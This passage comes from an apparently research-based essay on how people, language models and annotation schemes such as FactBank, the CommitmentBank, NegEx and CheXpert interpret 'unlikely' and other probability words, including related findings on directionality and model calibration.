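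Wintle and colleagues measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent. A participant who answered 1 to 15 percent shares 10 of the 19 points that the two ranges cover together, an overlap of 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent without guidance and 66 percent with the numbers in brackets. It was only about 40 percent with the link or the pop-up box, partly because half the participants never used them.

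### Why answers for negative phrases vary more

Participants in this experiment disagreed more about the negative phrases than the positive ones. Their best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of 20.7 points, compared with 13.0 for "likely". The figures for "very unlikely" and "very likely" were 21.1 and 12.9. "Unlikely" also had the least overlap with its official range.

Wintle and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that "likely" directs attention to an event that the sentence names, while "unlikely" directs it to the event not happening, which the sentence doesn't name and may be harder to judge. The other is that people may have less practice judging unlikely events, because they notice things that happen more than things that don't.

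Some people may simply be answering the wrong question. Someone who reads that an attack is "unlikely" might write 80 percent, meaning that they are 80 percent sure it won't happen. If one in ten of the quiz participants had reversed their answers this way, the standard deviation for "unlikely" would have been about 22 points instead of the actual 11.3.

The quiz data contain a hint of this. "Highly unlikely" and "remote chance" had the same median, 5 percent, and four in five answers to each were between 1 and 20 percent. But the standard deviation was 12.4 points for "highly unlikely" and 9.9 for "remote chance", probably because of a few very high answers. For plain "unlikely" and "likely", however, Thimons's figures are almost equal, at 11.3 and 10.3. The greater variability of negative phrases therefore seems to depend on the participants and the task, and may be weak evidence of how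 people normally understand the words.

### "Unlikely", "not likely" and "doubtful"

Under the threshold analysis, "not likely" is weaker than "unlikely". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, pooled ratings of 115 expressions from earlier studies, so the two can be compared.

| Expression | Pooled average | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| impossible | 0% | 559 |
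| not possible | 10.0% | 559 |
| improbable | 14.5% | 1,081 |
| not probable | 18.0% | 559 |
| unlikely | 19.8% | 1,752 |
| not likely | 21.3% | 474 |
| doubtful | 25.0% | 474 |
| not certain | 40.0% | 447 |

"Not likely" is only 1.5 points above "unlikely". This suggests that people usually read "not likely" as the stronger "likely not", as research on neg-raising predicts. "Not certain" doesn't neg-raise, and its average is near the middle of the scale. If people took it to mean "certain that not", the average would be close to zero.

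The averages for "not likely" alone are weaker evidence than they seem. A reader who takes "not likely" literally, as a probability of at most 50 percent, and considers every value up to 50 equally plausible would give an average estimate of 25 percent, four points above the pooled figure. Distinguishing the two readings requires knowing how many people accept "not likely" for an event with a 45 percent chance.

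A gap of 1.5 points could also come from the pooling. Some of the original studies reported averages and others reported ranges, for which Duan and colleagues took the midpoint. They also converted ratings on a seven-point scale to probabilities and weighted the results partly by each study's prominence. The method can easily produce differences this small, since two of their sources put "likely" at 72 and 70 percent. "Impossible" and "not possible" are 10 points apart, although they literally mean the same thing.

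"Doubtful" is about five points above "unlikely", but this may not be a real difference either. "Somewhat doubtful" and "somewhat unlikely" are in the opposite order, at 30 and 31 percent. In a smaller survey, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, the middle half of the answers ranged from 10 to 30 percent for both "unlikely" and "we doubt".

### Directionality

Directionality is the tendency of a phrase to draw attention either to an event happening (positive) or to it not happening (negative). "A chance" and "possible" are directionally positive, while "unlikely", "doubtful" and "uncertain" are directionally negative.

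Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, two psychologists who developed the idea in the 1990s, tested it by asking people to complete sentences. People explain why a tennis player has "a chance" of winning by mentioning her strengths, but explain why her win is "uncertain" by mentioning her opponent's. A second test is to add "very" or "highly", which raises the probability expressed by a positive phrase and lowers that expressed by a negative one. "Very likely" means a higher probability than "likely", but "very unlikely" means a lower one than "unlikely".

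Directionality does not depend on whether the event is good or bad. The negative phrase "It is unlikely that you have been infected" conveys good news, and the positive phrase "a high risk of death" conveys bad news. Directionality also depends only partly on the level of probability. According to Teigen, speakers tend to call a 60 percent probability "probable" if it has risen from 30 percent and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90 percent. "Unlikely" can similarly suggest that someone had expected the event, or that the speaker is correcting an estimate that was too high.

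These suggestions influence decisions. In one of Teigen and Brun's experiments, participants advised a patient named Marianne about a new treatment for migraine. Nearly all recommended it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told it was "quite uncertain" that it would. Teigen and Brun took both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35 percent. When the probability was given as a number, 58 percent recommended the treatment. A reader who takes only a number from such a phrase may miss advice that the speaker meant to give.

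### "Unlikely" in climate forecasts

The largest recent test of directionality concerns the IPCC's vocabulary. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments, with 4,150 participants, designed to test whether "unlikely" also makes scientists seem to disagree.

In the first experiment, 301 people in the UK read forecasts with one of four phrases and completed four tasks. They translated the phrase into a percentage. They completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because" with one of two reasons, that the area is close to a river or that it is far from one. They imagined a scientist in a televised discussion using the phrase about a rise of 3 degrees, and judged whether the scientist agreed with the others. Finally, they looked at a graph of projected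 sea level rises and chose an amount that fitted the phrase. The second experiment repeated the tasks with 481 people, two of the phrases and a simpler graph.

| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against | Thought the scientist agreed / disagreed | Chose an amount outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| Unlikely | 18.7% | 91% | 15% / 53% | 61% |
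| The likelihood is low | 17.7% | 86% | 28% / 35% | 40% |
| A small probability | 15.1% | 43% | 25% / 26% | 21% |
| A small possibility | 15.3% | 21% | 34% / 22% | 23% |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| Unlikely | 23.9% | 97% | 22% / 48% | 60% |
| A small possibility | 19.4% | 20% | 47% / 22% | 11% |

Directionality had a very large effect on the reasons participants chose, and a difference in probability can't explain it. In the second experiment, participants gave "unlikely" a significantly higher probability than "a small possibility", but nearly all of them still chose a reason why the flood wouldn't happen when it was described as "unlikely".

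The effect can occur without a negative word, since "the likelihood is low" still prompted mostly reasons against. A positive noun doesn't guarantee the opposite effect either. Participants were almost evenly split about "a small probability", perhaps because "small" counteracts "probability".

In the second experiment, the sea level graph showed how many climate models supported each amount, and 60 percent of the participants who read "unlikely" chose an amount that no model had produced. Juanchich and colleagues conclude that "unlikely" suggests extreme outcomes. Another possible explanation is that participants chose amounts that made the sentence true. "Unlikely" only sets an upper limit on the probability, so it is literally true of an event with almost no chance of happening. "There is a small possibility" also implies some chance, which is harder to defend for an amount outside every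 projection.

### Why "unlikely" sounds like disagreement

Later experiments used more realistic forecasts. In the third, 414 participants read newspaper headlines and estimated how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree. They thought more scientists would agree with a forecast that used "a small possibility" than with one that used "unlikely". The difference was large for rising temperatures in Australia (a standardised effect of 1.17) but small for falling rainfall in Africa (0.21). Participants also thought the "unlikely" forecast about temperature had weaker evidence behind it.

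In the fifth experiment, 802 people each read one of four IPCC forecasts about 3 degrees of warming. Those who read that it was "unlikely" expected, on average, 42 out of 100 scientists to agree. The average was 59 for "a small probability", 62 for "a 10–33% probability" and only 40 for "It is likely that global warming will not reach 3°C". Replacing "unlikely" with "likely not" therefore didn't increase expected agreement, even though "likely" is a positive word. In the fourth experiment, forecasts that used "likely" without "not", such as one that warming would likely be less than 2 degrees, did seem to have more support than the matching "unlikely" forecasts.

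Participants' own beliefs about the climate might explain some of this. A person who expects 3 degrees of warming, and thinks most scientists do too, has good reason to conclude that a scientist who calls it "unlikely" disagrees with most others. The sixth experiment, with 873 people, supports this explanation. For temperature, the wording affected perceived agreement when the forecast assumed low emissions and described less warming than participants expected. The wording had no significant effect when the forecast assumed high emissions and described more warming than they expected.

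But the wording evidently matters as well as beliefs, especially when a forecast says that something people expect probably won't happen. In the fifth experiment, "a 10–33% probability" contradicts the expectation of 3 degrees as much as "unlikely" does, yet participants thought that about 20 more scientists in every 100 would agree with it than with "unlikely".

It is less clear whether the wording changes how worried people are. In the sixth experiment, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely", but in the fifth, all four forecasts caused about the same concern. *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) offers some evidence about decisions from a role-playing game about landslides. Participants who read positive phrases were less likely to fail to take precautions that turned out to be necessary.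 Participants also trusted the positive phrases more, although they found the negative ones more useful for making a decision.

Directionality may also help explain why readers take "unlikely" to mean "not". Someone who hears that the Zogloxians are unlikely to have fought for women's rights is already thinking of reasons why they didn't. A percentage would give the same probability without pushing the reader as strongly toward those reasons.

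### Asking language models for a number

Early tests found that language models gave roughly the same numbers as people, but with less variation. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 17 probability words. For some, including "highly unlikely" and "improbable", the answers did not vary at all in one set of contexts. Repeated answers from one model are therefore a poor substitute for answers from many people.

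*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It compared their answers for 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", with Mosteller and Youtz's averages.

The first prompt asked for the probability that "the event described by the word" would happen, as a whole number from 0 to 100. It defined 0 as definitely not happening, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as definitely happening. Because some models had reversed the scale in preliminary tests, it also stated that a higher number always meant a more likely event. The second prompt asked for the number and a reason of three or four sentences. Each model answered each prompt ten times per word.

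On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave nearly the same figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent among the models and 37 among people.

Asking a model for a reason usually made its answers more consistent but also caused some strange mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale for "impossible", and in one case estimated a 90 percent chance. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing, rather than the probability that "almost certain" expresses.

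### Do opposites add up to 100?

If "unlikely" means 20 percent and "likely" means 80, the two add up to 100. Petridis and colleagues measured how far pairs of opposites depart from this. For a word w with opposite w′, and with μ standing for the average number that a word receives, the complementarity gap is:

D(w, w′) = μ(w) + μ(w′) − 100

A gap of zero means that the numbers for the two words add up to 100, and a negative gap means that they add up to less.

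| Pair | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −2 | −0.1 |
| very unlikely / very likely | −7 | −4.3 |
| improbable / probable | −16 | −8.8 |
| unlikely / likely | −15 | −4.3 |

Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule accounts for most of the human gaps. If "likely" is 70 percent and "unlikely" is 15, they add up to 85 rather than 100, a gap of −15. If "very likely" is 85 and "very unlikely" is 7.5, the gap is −7.5. This agreement isn't independent evidence for the rule, because the rule and the gaps come from the same data.

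The models' words are closer to mirror images. This may partly reflect a difference between old and new studies, although Petridis and colleagues treat it as a difference between models and people. In Kucharski's quiz, the averages give a gap of −8.4 for "unlikely" and "likely". In Wintle and colleagues' study, the gap was about −3 when participants saw the phrases alone and +2 when they saw them in sentences. Some of those participants had seen the official numbers, but this made no detectable difference to their answers for the phrases alone. The models' gap of −4.3 is well within the range of these human results.

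### An upward bias for negative words?

The abstract of *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions", but the paper's results are less definite. Models gave higher numbers than people for both negative and positive words, and both differences were statistically significant. An effect specific to negation would be a larger upward bias for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable".

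That extra bias averaged 2.1 points over the 19 models with the first prompt, but the median was 0.9 points, so a few models with large differences raise the average. Two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.05 and 0.067. The extra bias was not significant when models also gave a reason. Petridis and colleagues call it "suggestive rather than established".

There is firmer evidence that asking for a reason reduces whatever difference a model has between negative and positive words, which happened in 13 of the 19 models (p = 0.006). But this result is about the effect of the prompt and doesn't establish that models in general have an extra bias.

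Even the models' general upward bias depends on which standard they are compared with. The halving rule implies about 15 percent for "unlikely", but the quiz average is 19 percent, and Wintle and colleagues found 22 and 29 percent. A model that answers 20 percent is therefore too high by the halving rule, which is the older standard, but about right by the newer ones. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that usage may have changed since 1990.

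The practical risk also depends on what probability patients attach to "unlikely". If a model means 25 percent when it writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient who takes the word to mean 15 percent will be too confident of avoiding them. But if patients take it to mean 22 percent, the misunderstanding is slight compared with the differences among patients in how they read the word.

### From number to word and back

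The first two prompts test only how a model reads probability words, so Petridis and colleagues added a roundtrip test that also covers how it chooses them. They gave the model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for the word or short phrase that best described it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own word or phrase and asked for a number. If a model turns 20 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 25, the roundtrip error is 5 points. Each model completed 150 trials.

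Some error is unavoidable because a model has fewer words than there are numbers. Suppose its words convert back to only k different numbers, spaced to minimize the error. Each number covers a range 100/k points wide, and the average distance from the midpoint of a range is a quarter of its width, or 25/k. With five numbers, the lowest possible average error is 5 points. A model that ignores the question and always answers 50 has an average error of 25 points.

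GPT-5.5 had the lowest error, 4.5 points, where the lowest possible with the 15 numbers it used was 1.7. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 15. Four models did worse than always answering 50: Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4 nano, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. Mistral-7B's answers were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Larger models generally did better. In the GPT-5 family, the error was 4.6 points for the full model, 9.0 for a mini version and 26.8 for a nano version.

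A low error shows that a model is consistent, not that it agrees with people. A model that called a 20 percent chance "likely" and then translated "likely" back into 20 percent would have no error. The larger models probably don't swap words this way, since they put the words in the usual order when given the first prompt.

### When the model has its own opinion

These prompts contained only a probability word, but in normal use the word comes with a claim that the model may already have information about. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that information affects how models interpret another speaker. The task was to report how probable the speaker considered a statement, regardless of the model's own estimate.

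Suppose Ann says it is unlikely that a certain city is a capital. A person or model asked how likely Ann thinks this is should answer about 20 percent, whether or not the city is a capital. Seven of the ten models translated such expressions into numbers much as people do. But they tended to give a higher number for the same expression when the statement was true than when it was false. The truth of the statement also affected people's answers, but much less.

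A model that makes this error may still interpret "unlikely" correctly. It may assign the word a reasonable number and then adjust that number towards its own estimate, which would be sensible if the question were about the city. Reading tests in which the text contradicts what a model learned in training raise a similar problem.

The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and there seems to be no direct retest on newer ones. Petridis and colleagues left out speakers and statements to isolate the meaning of the words, so their better results for recent models don't show whether the effect has shrunk.

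### Whether a model's own hedges track its accuracy

A model can also use probability words about its own answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The words can report an estimate from another method, or the model can produce the estimate and the words together. In the second case, there is no separate number to compare the words with, but researchers can still check whether the answers are correct.

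Duan and colleagues asked models to include uncertainty expressions in their answers to questions about mathematics, science and medicine. They converted each expression into a number using their table of human averages, then subtracted that number from 1 to get an uncertainty score. If an answer contained several expressions, they averaged the scores. They then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the expressions carry no information about accuracy.

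The hedges were somewhat informative. The score was above 0.5 in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where the score was 0.41, so GPT-4o expressed slightly more confidence in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

Duan and colleagues then replaced the human averages with values learned from the model's correct and incorrect answers. Their method, VOCAL, adjusts the value of each expression so that correct answers receive high confidence and wrong ones low confidence. This raised GPT-4o's score on the mathematics problems to about 0.6. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's learned value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with a human average of 0.853, and its value for "likely" was zero.

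These values reflect how often GPT-4o's answers were correct when it used each expression, so they don't show that it takes "likely" to mean "impossible". A forecaster who says "likely" and is usually wrong may understand the word but be bad at forecasting. The highest value in the list is exactly 1 and the lowest exactly 0, which suggests that Duan and colleagues rescaled them. If so, the zero means only that "likely" had the lowest value.

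The published list of learned values contains no negative expressions. This is understandable, because a model normally states the answer it favours and has little reason to call that answer "unlikely". But VOCAL might also have difficulty with negative words. To get stable values for rare expressions, it adds a penalty when similar expressions receive different values:

γ × Σ W(i, j) × (c(i) − c(j))²

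Here c(i) and c(j) are the values of two expressions, W(i, j) is their similarity, and γ controls the strength of the penalty. By default, VOCAL measures similarity by the proportion of three-character sequences that two expressions share. "Likely" has four such sequences and "unlikely" has those four plus two more, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The similarity between "likely" and "very likely" is below 0.5, so the penalty pulls "likely" more strongly towards its opposite than towards "very likely". The penalty is weak by default and matters mostly for expressions with little data, which probably include "unlikely" in a model's own answers.

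## How corpora and benchmarks label doubt

If a radiology report contains the sentence "It is unlikely that the patient has pneumonia", the correct label for the claim that the patient has pneumonia may be "probably not", "uncertain", "neutral", "contradiction", "possible" or "absent", depending on the labelling scheme. Some schemes record what follows from the sentence, others what its writer believes, and others what readers conclude. These usually match for "not" but differ for "unlikely". Researchers train and test language models on such labels, so a reading that is correct on one benchmark may be marked wrong on another.

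### FactBank's grid

FactBank is a collection of 208 news documents in which trained annotators judged about 9,500 events. For each event, they recorded who takes a position on it (the source) and made two judgements that form a grid: how certain the source is, and whether the source presents the event as happening or as not happening.

| | Happening (+) | Not happening (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (CT) | The patient has pneumonia | The patient does not have pneumonia |
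| Probable (PR) | The patient probably has pneumonia | It is unlikely that the patient has pneumonia |
| Possible (PS) | The patient may have pneumonia | The patient may not have pneumonia |

Another label, Uu, is for sources that don't know or don't commit themselves. If the report reads "The radiologist said that pneumonia was unlikely", the radiologist's label is PR− and the writer's is Uu.

The instructions to annotators, which Saurí (2008), in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, set out, list "likely" and "it's likely" as signs of probability but don't mention "unlikely". Annotators have to work out the label. They first remove any negation and modality, which leaves "The patient has pneumonia". They then check which continuations the same source could add to the original sentence:

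- "But he has it" is contradictory.
- "But he probably has it" is contradictory too.
- "But it is possible that he has it" is acceptable.

This pattern means "probable". The second continuation is also acceptable after "The patient may not have pneumonia", but none of the continuations is acceptable after "The patient does not have pneumonia". De Marneffe, Manning and Potts quote a real example from FactBank, in which a news story reports that a bidding war for a British car maker "seems unlikely". FactBank labels the bidding war PR−.

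*Are You Sure That This Happened?* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2012) lists "unlikely" and "improbable" as PR− words. It describes PR− as "not probable", but the guidelines define it as "probably not the case". The difference is easy to miss because of neg-raising, in which "not probable" is often understood as "probably not".

PR− is also very rare, accounting for 56 of FactBank's 13,460 judgements, so a program that never used it would lose at most about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Annotators agreed on it less than on any other label that Saurí and Pustejovsky report. Scoring one annotator's labels against the other's gave an F1 score (which combines missed and false labels, with a maximum of 1) of 0.46 for PR−, compared with 0.83 for CT− and 0.93 for CT+.

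### Computing a label for "not unlikely"

Saurí and Pustejovsky also built a program, De Facto, that computes these labels from word lists and grammatical structure. Each adjective has a basic value, and a table of rules changes it when the adjective is negated. Their rules give these results:

| Adjective | Basic value | Value after "it is not" |
|---|---|---|
| possible | PS+ | CT− |
| likely | PR+ | PR− |
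| certain | CT+ | PS− |
| impossible | CT− | PS+ |
| unlikely | PR− | PR+ |

The first four results match how people use the words, including the shift from "not likely" to "probably not". The last result is too strong because it treats the two negatives in "not unlikely" as cancelling out. Saurí and Pustejovsky note that their results for combinations involving "probable" are only estimates, because these combinations are very rare in real text.

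De Facto had an overall F1 of 0.80 on 2,192 test judgements, but this evaluation can't show whether it handles "unlikely" well, because the correct label was never PR− ("probably not").

### Polarity signatures

In 2006, Rowan Nairn, Cleo Condoravdi and Lauri Karttunen proposed a stricter system that records only what follows from a sentence. Each predicate has a signature, which shows what it implies about its complement in a positive context and in a negative one. A plus means the complement is true, and a minus means it is false. The last two rows below apply the same method to adjectives.

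| Predicate | In a positive context | In a negative context |
|---|---|---|
| manage to | + | − |
| forget to | − | + |
| force someone to | + | nothing |
| refuse to | − | nothing |
| know that | + | + |
| impossible that | − | nothing |
| unlikely that | nothing | nothing |

The advantage of signatures is that they can be chained from the outermost predicate inwards. A standard example is "Ed did not forget to force Dave to leave".

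1. "Not" puts "forget" in a negative context.
2. In a negative context, "forget to" has a plus, so Ed did force Dave.
3. "Force" is therefore in a positive context, where it has a plus, so Dave left.

In "It is unlikely that Ed forgot to force Dave to leave", the chain of inference stops at "unlikely", which entails nothing about whether Ed forgot. That is correct as entailment, but a reader would reasonably conclude that Dave probably left, and signatures cannot record "probably".

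### From a grid to a scale

Other researchers replaced the grid with a numerical scale. *Neural models of factuality* (2018) describes a combined dataset that converts FactBank's labels to a scale from −3 to 3, on which "certainly not" is −3, "probably not" is −2 and "possibly not" is −1. The sentence about pneumonia therefore scores −2.

This scale doesn't measure probability, because the sign of the number depends on the directionality of the phrase. By FactBank's tests, "There is a small possibility that the patient has pneumonia" is a positive sentence with the label "possible", which puts it at +1. Yet in the experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, people gave "a small possibility" a slightly lower probability than "unlikely". Two phrases that mean about 20 percent can therefore end up three points apart.

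Some newer datasets use fewer levels. *MAVEN-Fact* (2024) has no "probable" level, only "certain", "possible" and "unknown". *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) counts over 112,000 events in it, more than ten times as many as in FactBank. Its closest label for "unlikely" is "possible not to happen", which also covers "The patient may not have pneumonia". A doctor could add "but he probably does" to that sentence, but not to "The patient is unlikely to have pneumonia".

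*Modality and Negation in Event Extraction* (Bijl de Vroe, Guillou and colleagues, 2021) gives "uncertain" as the right answer to "Did the protesters attack the police?" when the text is "Protesters are unlikely to have attacked the police". The paper's program, MONTEE, can find both a modal word and a negation in the same sentence but outputs only one tag. The modal tag takes priority, because an event that "might not" happen is still uncertain. The paper's word list separately grades each modal expression from 0 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely"), with 1 for "probably not", which preserves some information about how likely the event is.

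Another solution is to combine negation and modality in one label. Baker, Bloodgood and colleagues (2012), in *Use of Modality and Negation in Semantically-Informed Syntactic MT*, tag the verb in "we can not hand over Dr. Khan" as "NOTAble", which records both the ability and its negation.

### The CommitmentBank

The scale that readers of NLI research are most likely to see comes from the CommitmentBank, a set of 1,200 short passages from news, fiction and telephone conversations. Each passage ends in a sentence with a clause, such as "she had a sense of humor", embedded under a verb that is negated, questioned, modified by a modal or inside an if-clause. For each passage, at least eight people rated how certain the speaker was that the clause was true, from −3 (certain it was false) through 0 (not certain either way) to 3 (certain it was true).

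A sentence with "unlikely" is hard to place on this scale. The speaker isn't certain whether the patient has pneumonia, which matches the description of 0, but leans towards "no", which is a reason to choose −1 or −2. Raters who understand the sentence in the same way could therefore give it different numbers.

In *The CommitmentBank*, De Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser list 48 embedding predicates. All are verbs, and "doubt" isn't among them. They searched for modals such as "possible" and "probable", but apparently not "unlikely" or "improbable". The nearest equivalent to the missing words is negated "think", as in "I don't think that", which accounts for 265 of the 1,200 passages.

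### Neutral or contradiction

An NLI example could pair the premise "It is unlikely that the patient has pneumonia" with the hypothesis "The patient has pneumonia". For SNLI, a large dataset from 2015, annotators read a picture caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The dataset labels these sentences entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively. By that standard, the pneumonia hypothesis is neutral because it might be true.

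An older, less strict definition, from 2008 work on contradiction by de Marneffe, Anna Rafferty and Manning, says that two sentences contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. Even under this definition, saying that pneumonia is unlikely doesn't clearly contradict saying that the patient has it. If "unlikely" means about 20 percent, then when a well-informed doctor calls pneumonia unlikely, the patient will have it about one time in five, which is not extremely unlikely.

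The NLI version of the CommitmentBank leads to the opposite label. Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, converted the ratings as follows:

- **Entailment:** at least 80 percent of the ratings are between 1 and 3.
- **Neutral:** at least 80 percent are exactly 0.
- **Contradiction:** at least 80 percent are between −3 and −1.

They discarded all other passages. Suppose ten people rate the sentence about pneumonia. If eight choose −1 and two choose 0, it is labeled a contradiction, even though nobody thought the speaker was certain. If seven choose −1 and three choose 0, it is discarded. It can be labeled neutral only if at least eight people choose 0, ignoring which way the speaker leans.

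In one published example, analysts said that a business deal "doesn't suggest Japan is opening up to more foreign takeovers". This leaves open whether Japan is opening up, and the average rating was only −1.2, but the label is contradiction. The conversion kept 556 of the 1,200 passages and labeled 268 of those contradiction and only 37 neutral. Many of the contradictions have the form "I don't think that p", which FactBank's guidelines label "probably not".

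The converted dataset became part of SuperGLUE, a widely used set of tests for language models. A few fixed rules, including one that labels every remaining negated passage a contradiction, got 81 percent of the answers right. The test therefore does little to reward a model for distinguishing "probably not" from "not".

In extractive question answering, a system must either copy its answer from the text or report that the text has none. If the text is "The patient doesn't have pneumonia" and the question is "What illness does the patient have?", the system should report that there is no answer.

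### Absent or possible in clinical text

Medical researchers often want a list of each patient's conditions. Their programs find disease names in text and classify each mention as affirmed or not. NegEx, which Wendy Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, does this with lists of phrases. It marks a disease as negated if "no", "denies" or "without" comes shortly before it. It does the same if the disease is followed by a phrase from a second, shorter list, which includes "unlikely".

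NegEx treats "Pneumonia is unlikely" the same way as "No pneumonia". In "It is unlikely that the patient has pneumonia", "unlikely" comes before the disease. A version of NegEx that looks for "unlikely" only after the disease will miss it and record the pneumonia as present, which is worse than recording it as "absent" or "uncertain".

In the 2010 i2b2 competition, systems had to label each medical problem as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or associated with someone other than the patient. The guidelines explicitly count "unlikely" and "probably not" as possible, just like "likely" and "probable", because "possible" takes precedence over "absent". This reflects that "unlikely" leaves the question open, but pneumonia gets the same label whether the patient probably has it or probably doesn't.

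CheXpert, a Stanford collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays released in 2019, shows how merging different degrees of doubt under one label can do harm. A program labelled each of 14 observations in the accompanying reports, including pneumonia, as positive, negative or uncertain, or left it blank. The uncertain label covers a radiologist's doubt about a diagnosis, so it should include "unlikely", but the label the program assigns depends on its phrase patterns.

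Irvin and colleagues, who built CheXpert, then used the labels to train programs that read the X-rays themselves. They compared several ways of using the uncertain labels, such as ignoring them, counting them all as negative or counting them all as positive. Counting them as positive is reasonable for "probable pneumonia", but when the radiologist wrote "pneumonia is unlikely", it teaches the program the opposite of what the radiologist believed.

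The table shows the label for "It is unlikely that the patient has pneumonia" under each scheme.

| Scheme | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FactBank | Probably not | Continuation tests, and a later word list that includes "unlikely" |
| *MAVEN-Fact* | Possibly not | Closest available label |
| MONTEE | Uncertain | "Unlikely" is an example in the paper |
| Polarity signatures | No inference | Neither p nor not-p follows |
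| SNLI | Neutral | The hypothesis might be true |
| CommitmentBank as NLI | Contradiction, or discarded | Depends on how many people rate it below 0 |
| Extractive question answering | No answer | The text names no illness that the patient has |
| NegEx | Absent, or present if the rule misses it | "Unlikely" is on the list of following phrases |
| i2b2 | Possible | The guidelines name "unlikely" |
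| CheXpert | Uncertain | Definition of the label |

### When annotators disagree

Labeling sentences this way assumes that each has one correct answer under a given scheme. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts tested this assumption by asking ordinary readers to relabel 642 FactBank sentences, with ten readers per sentence. FactBank's annotators had to ignore what they knew about the world and treat all sources as equally reliable. The new readers only had to decide whether the event had happened or would happen.

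The readers agreed much less about doubt than about denial. Their agreement was 0.80 for "certainly not" and 0.34 for "probably not", on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 162 of the 642 sentences, at least two labels each received three or more votes, which is hard to attribute to carelessness.

De Marneffe and colleagues then repeated the task with five labels: yes, probable, possible, no and unknown. They left out "probably not" because they considered it logically equivalent to "possibly". The two aren't equivalent, since an event with a 90 percent chance is also possible, but "possible" is true of most unlikely events. Readers rarely chose "possible", and mostly labelled the "probably not" sentences "no". So when a scheme has no label for a negative leaning, readers tend to keep the negative judgment and drop the uncertainty. An NLI annotator choosing between neutral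 and contradiction faces much the same choice.

In 47 sentences, the readers' votes were split about evenly between "unknown" and something else. In 35 of these, the other votes all leaned towards the event happening or all leaned towards it not happening. The readers disagreed about whether to go beyond the literal meaning, but those who did usually leaned the same way. If this holds for "unlikely", the votes should split between "unknown" and "no", with hardly any for "yes".

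In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found similar divisions in NLI. They collected 50 sliding-scale ratings for each of about 500 sentence pairs from existing datasets. If people disagreed only because some were careless, the ratings for each pair should have formed a single cluster around the right answer. For about a fifth of the pairs, two or more clusters fitted the ratings better than one, and showing people more context didn't remove the disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski didn't select the pairs for words of doubt, so their result doesn't show how often "unlikely" divides readers.

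An average rating can hide disagreement among raters. The average is −1 if ten people all rate a sentence −1, but also if five choose 0 because they think the matter is open and five choose −2 because they think the speaker doubts it. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts conclude that researchers should record the whole distribution of answers and train programs to predict it.

A single label is easiest to justify when annotators are given a narrow question. "Does it follow that the patient has pneumonia?" and "What does the writer express about it?" each have a definite answer after "unlikely", even if some annotators get it wrong. FactBank's overall agreement of 0.81 suggests that trained people can apply narrow criteria consistently, although its low score for "probably not" shows that they too found doubt hard to label. The answer to "Did it happen?", however, depends on how far a reader trusts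 the writer and how much risk of error the reader accepts, so a single label hides legitimate differences between readers. Most NLI datasets have been vague about which kind of question annotators should answer, and the label for "unlikely" depends on which kind it is.

### What negation benchmarks cover

Negation benchmarks largely avoid this problem by leaving out words like "unlikely". The early ones asked models to fill in a blank. In *What BERT Is Not* (2020), Allyson Ettinger gave BERT "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", and found that it favoured "bird" after both. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze ran a similar test that year with facts such as "Birds can fly", and models often completed "Birds cannot" with "fly". Both tests used only plain negation, on models that are now long out of date.

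NLI benchmarks followed the same approach. In 2020, Md Mosharaf Hossain and colleagues made new pairs by adding "not" to the main verbs of existing sentences. ScoNe, released in 2023, varies how many negations a sentence contains and whether they affect the conclusion, but it doesn't vary the type of word.

CondaQA (2022) is the main exception among the older sets. It has 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages, with more than 200 different expressions of negation, including words with negative prefixes. But it puts "unlikely" in the same group as other prefixed words such as "unhappy" and "unable", so the score on that group doesn't show how a model handles doubt.

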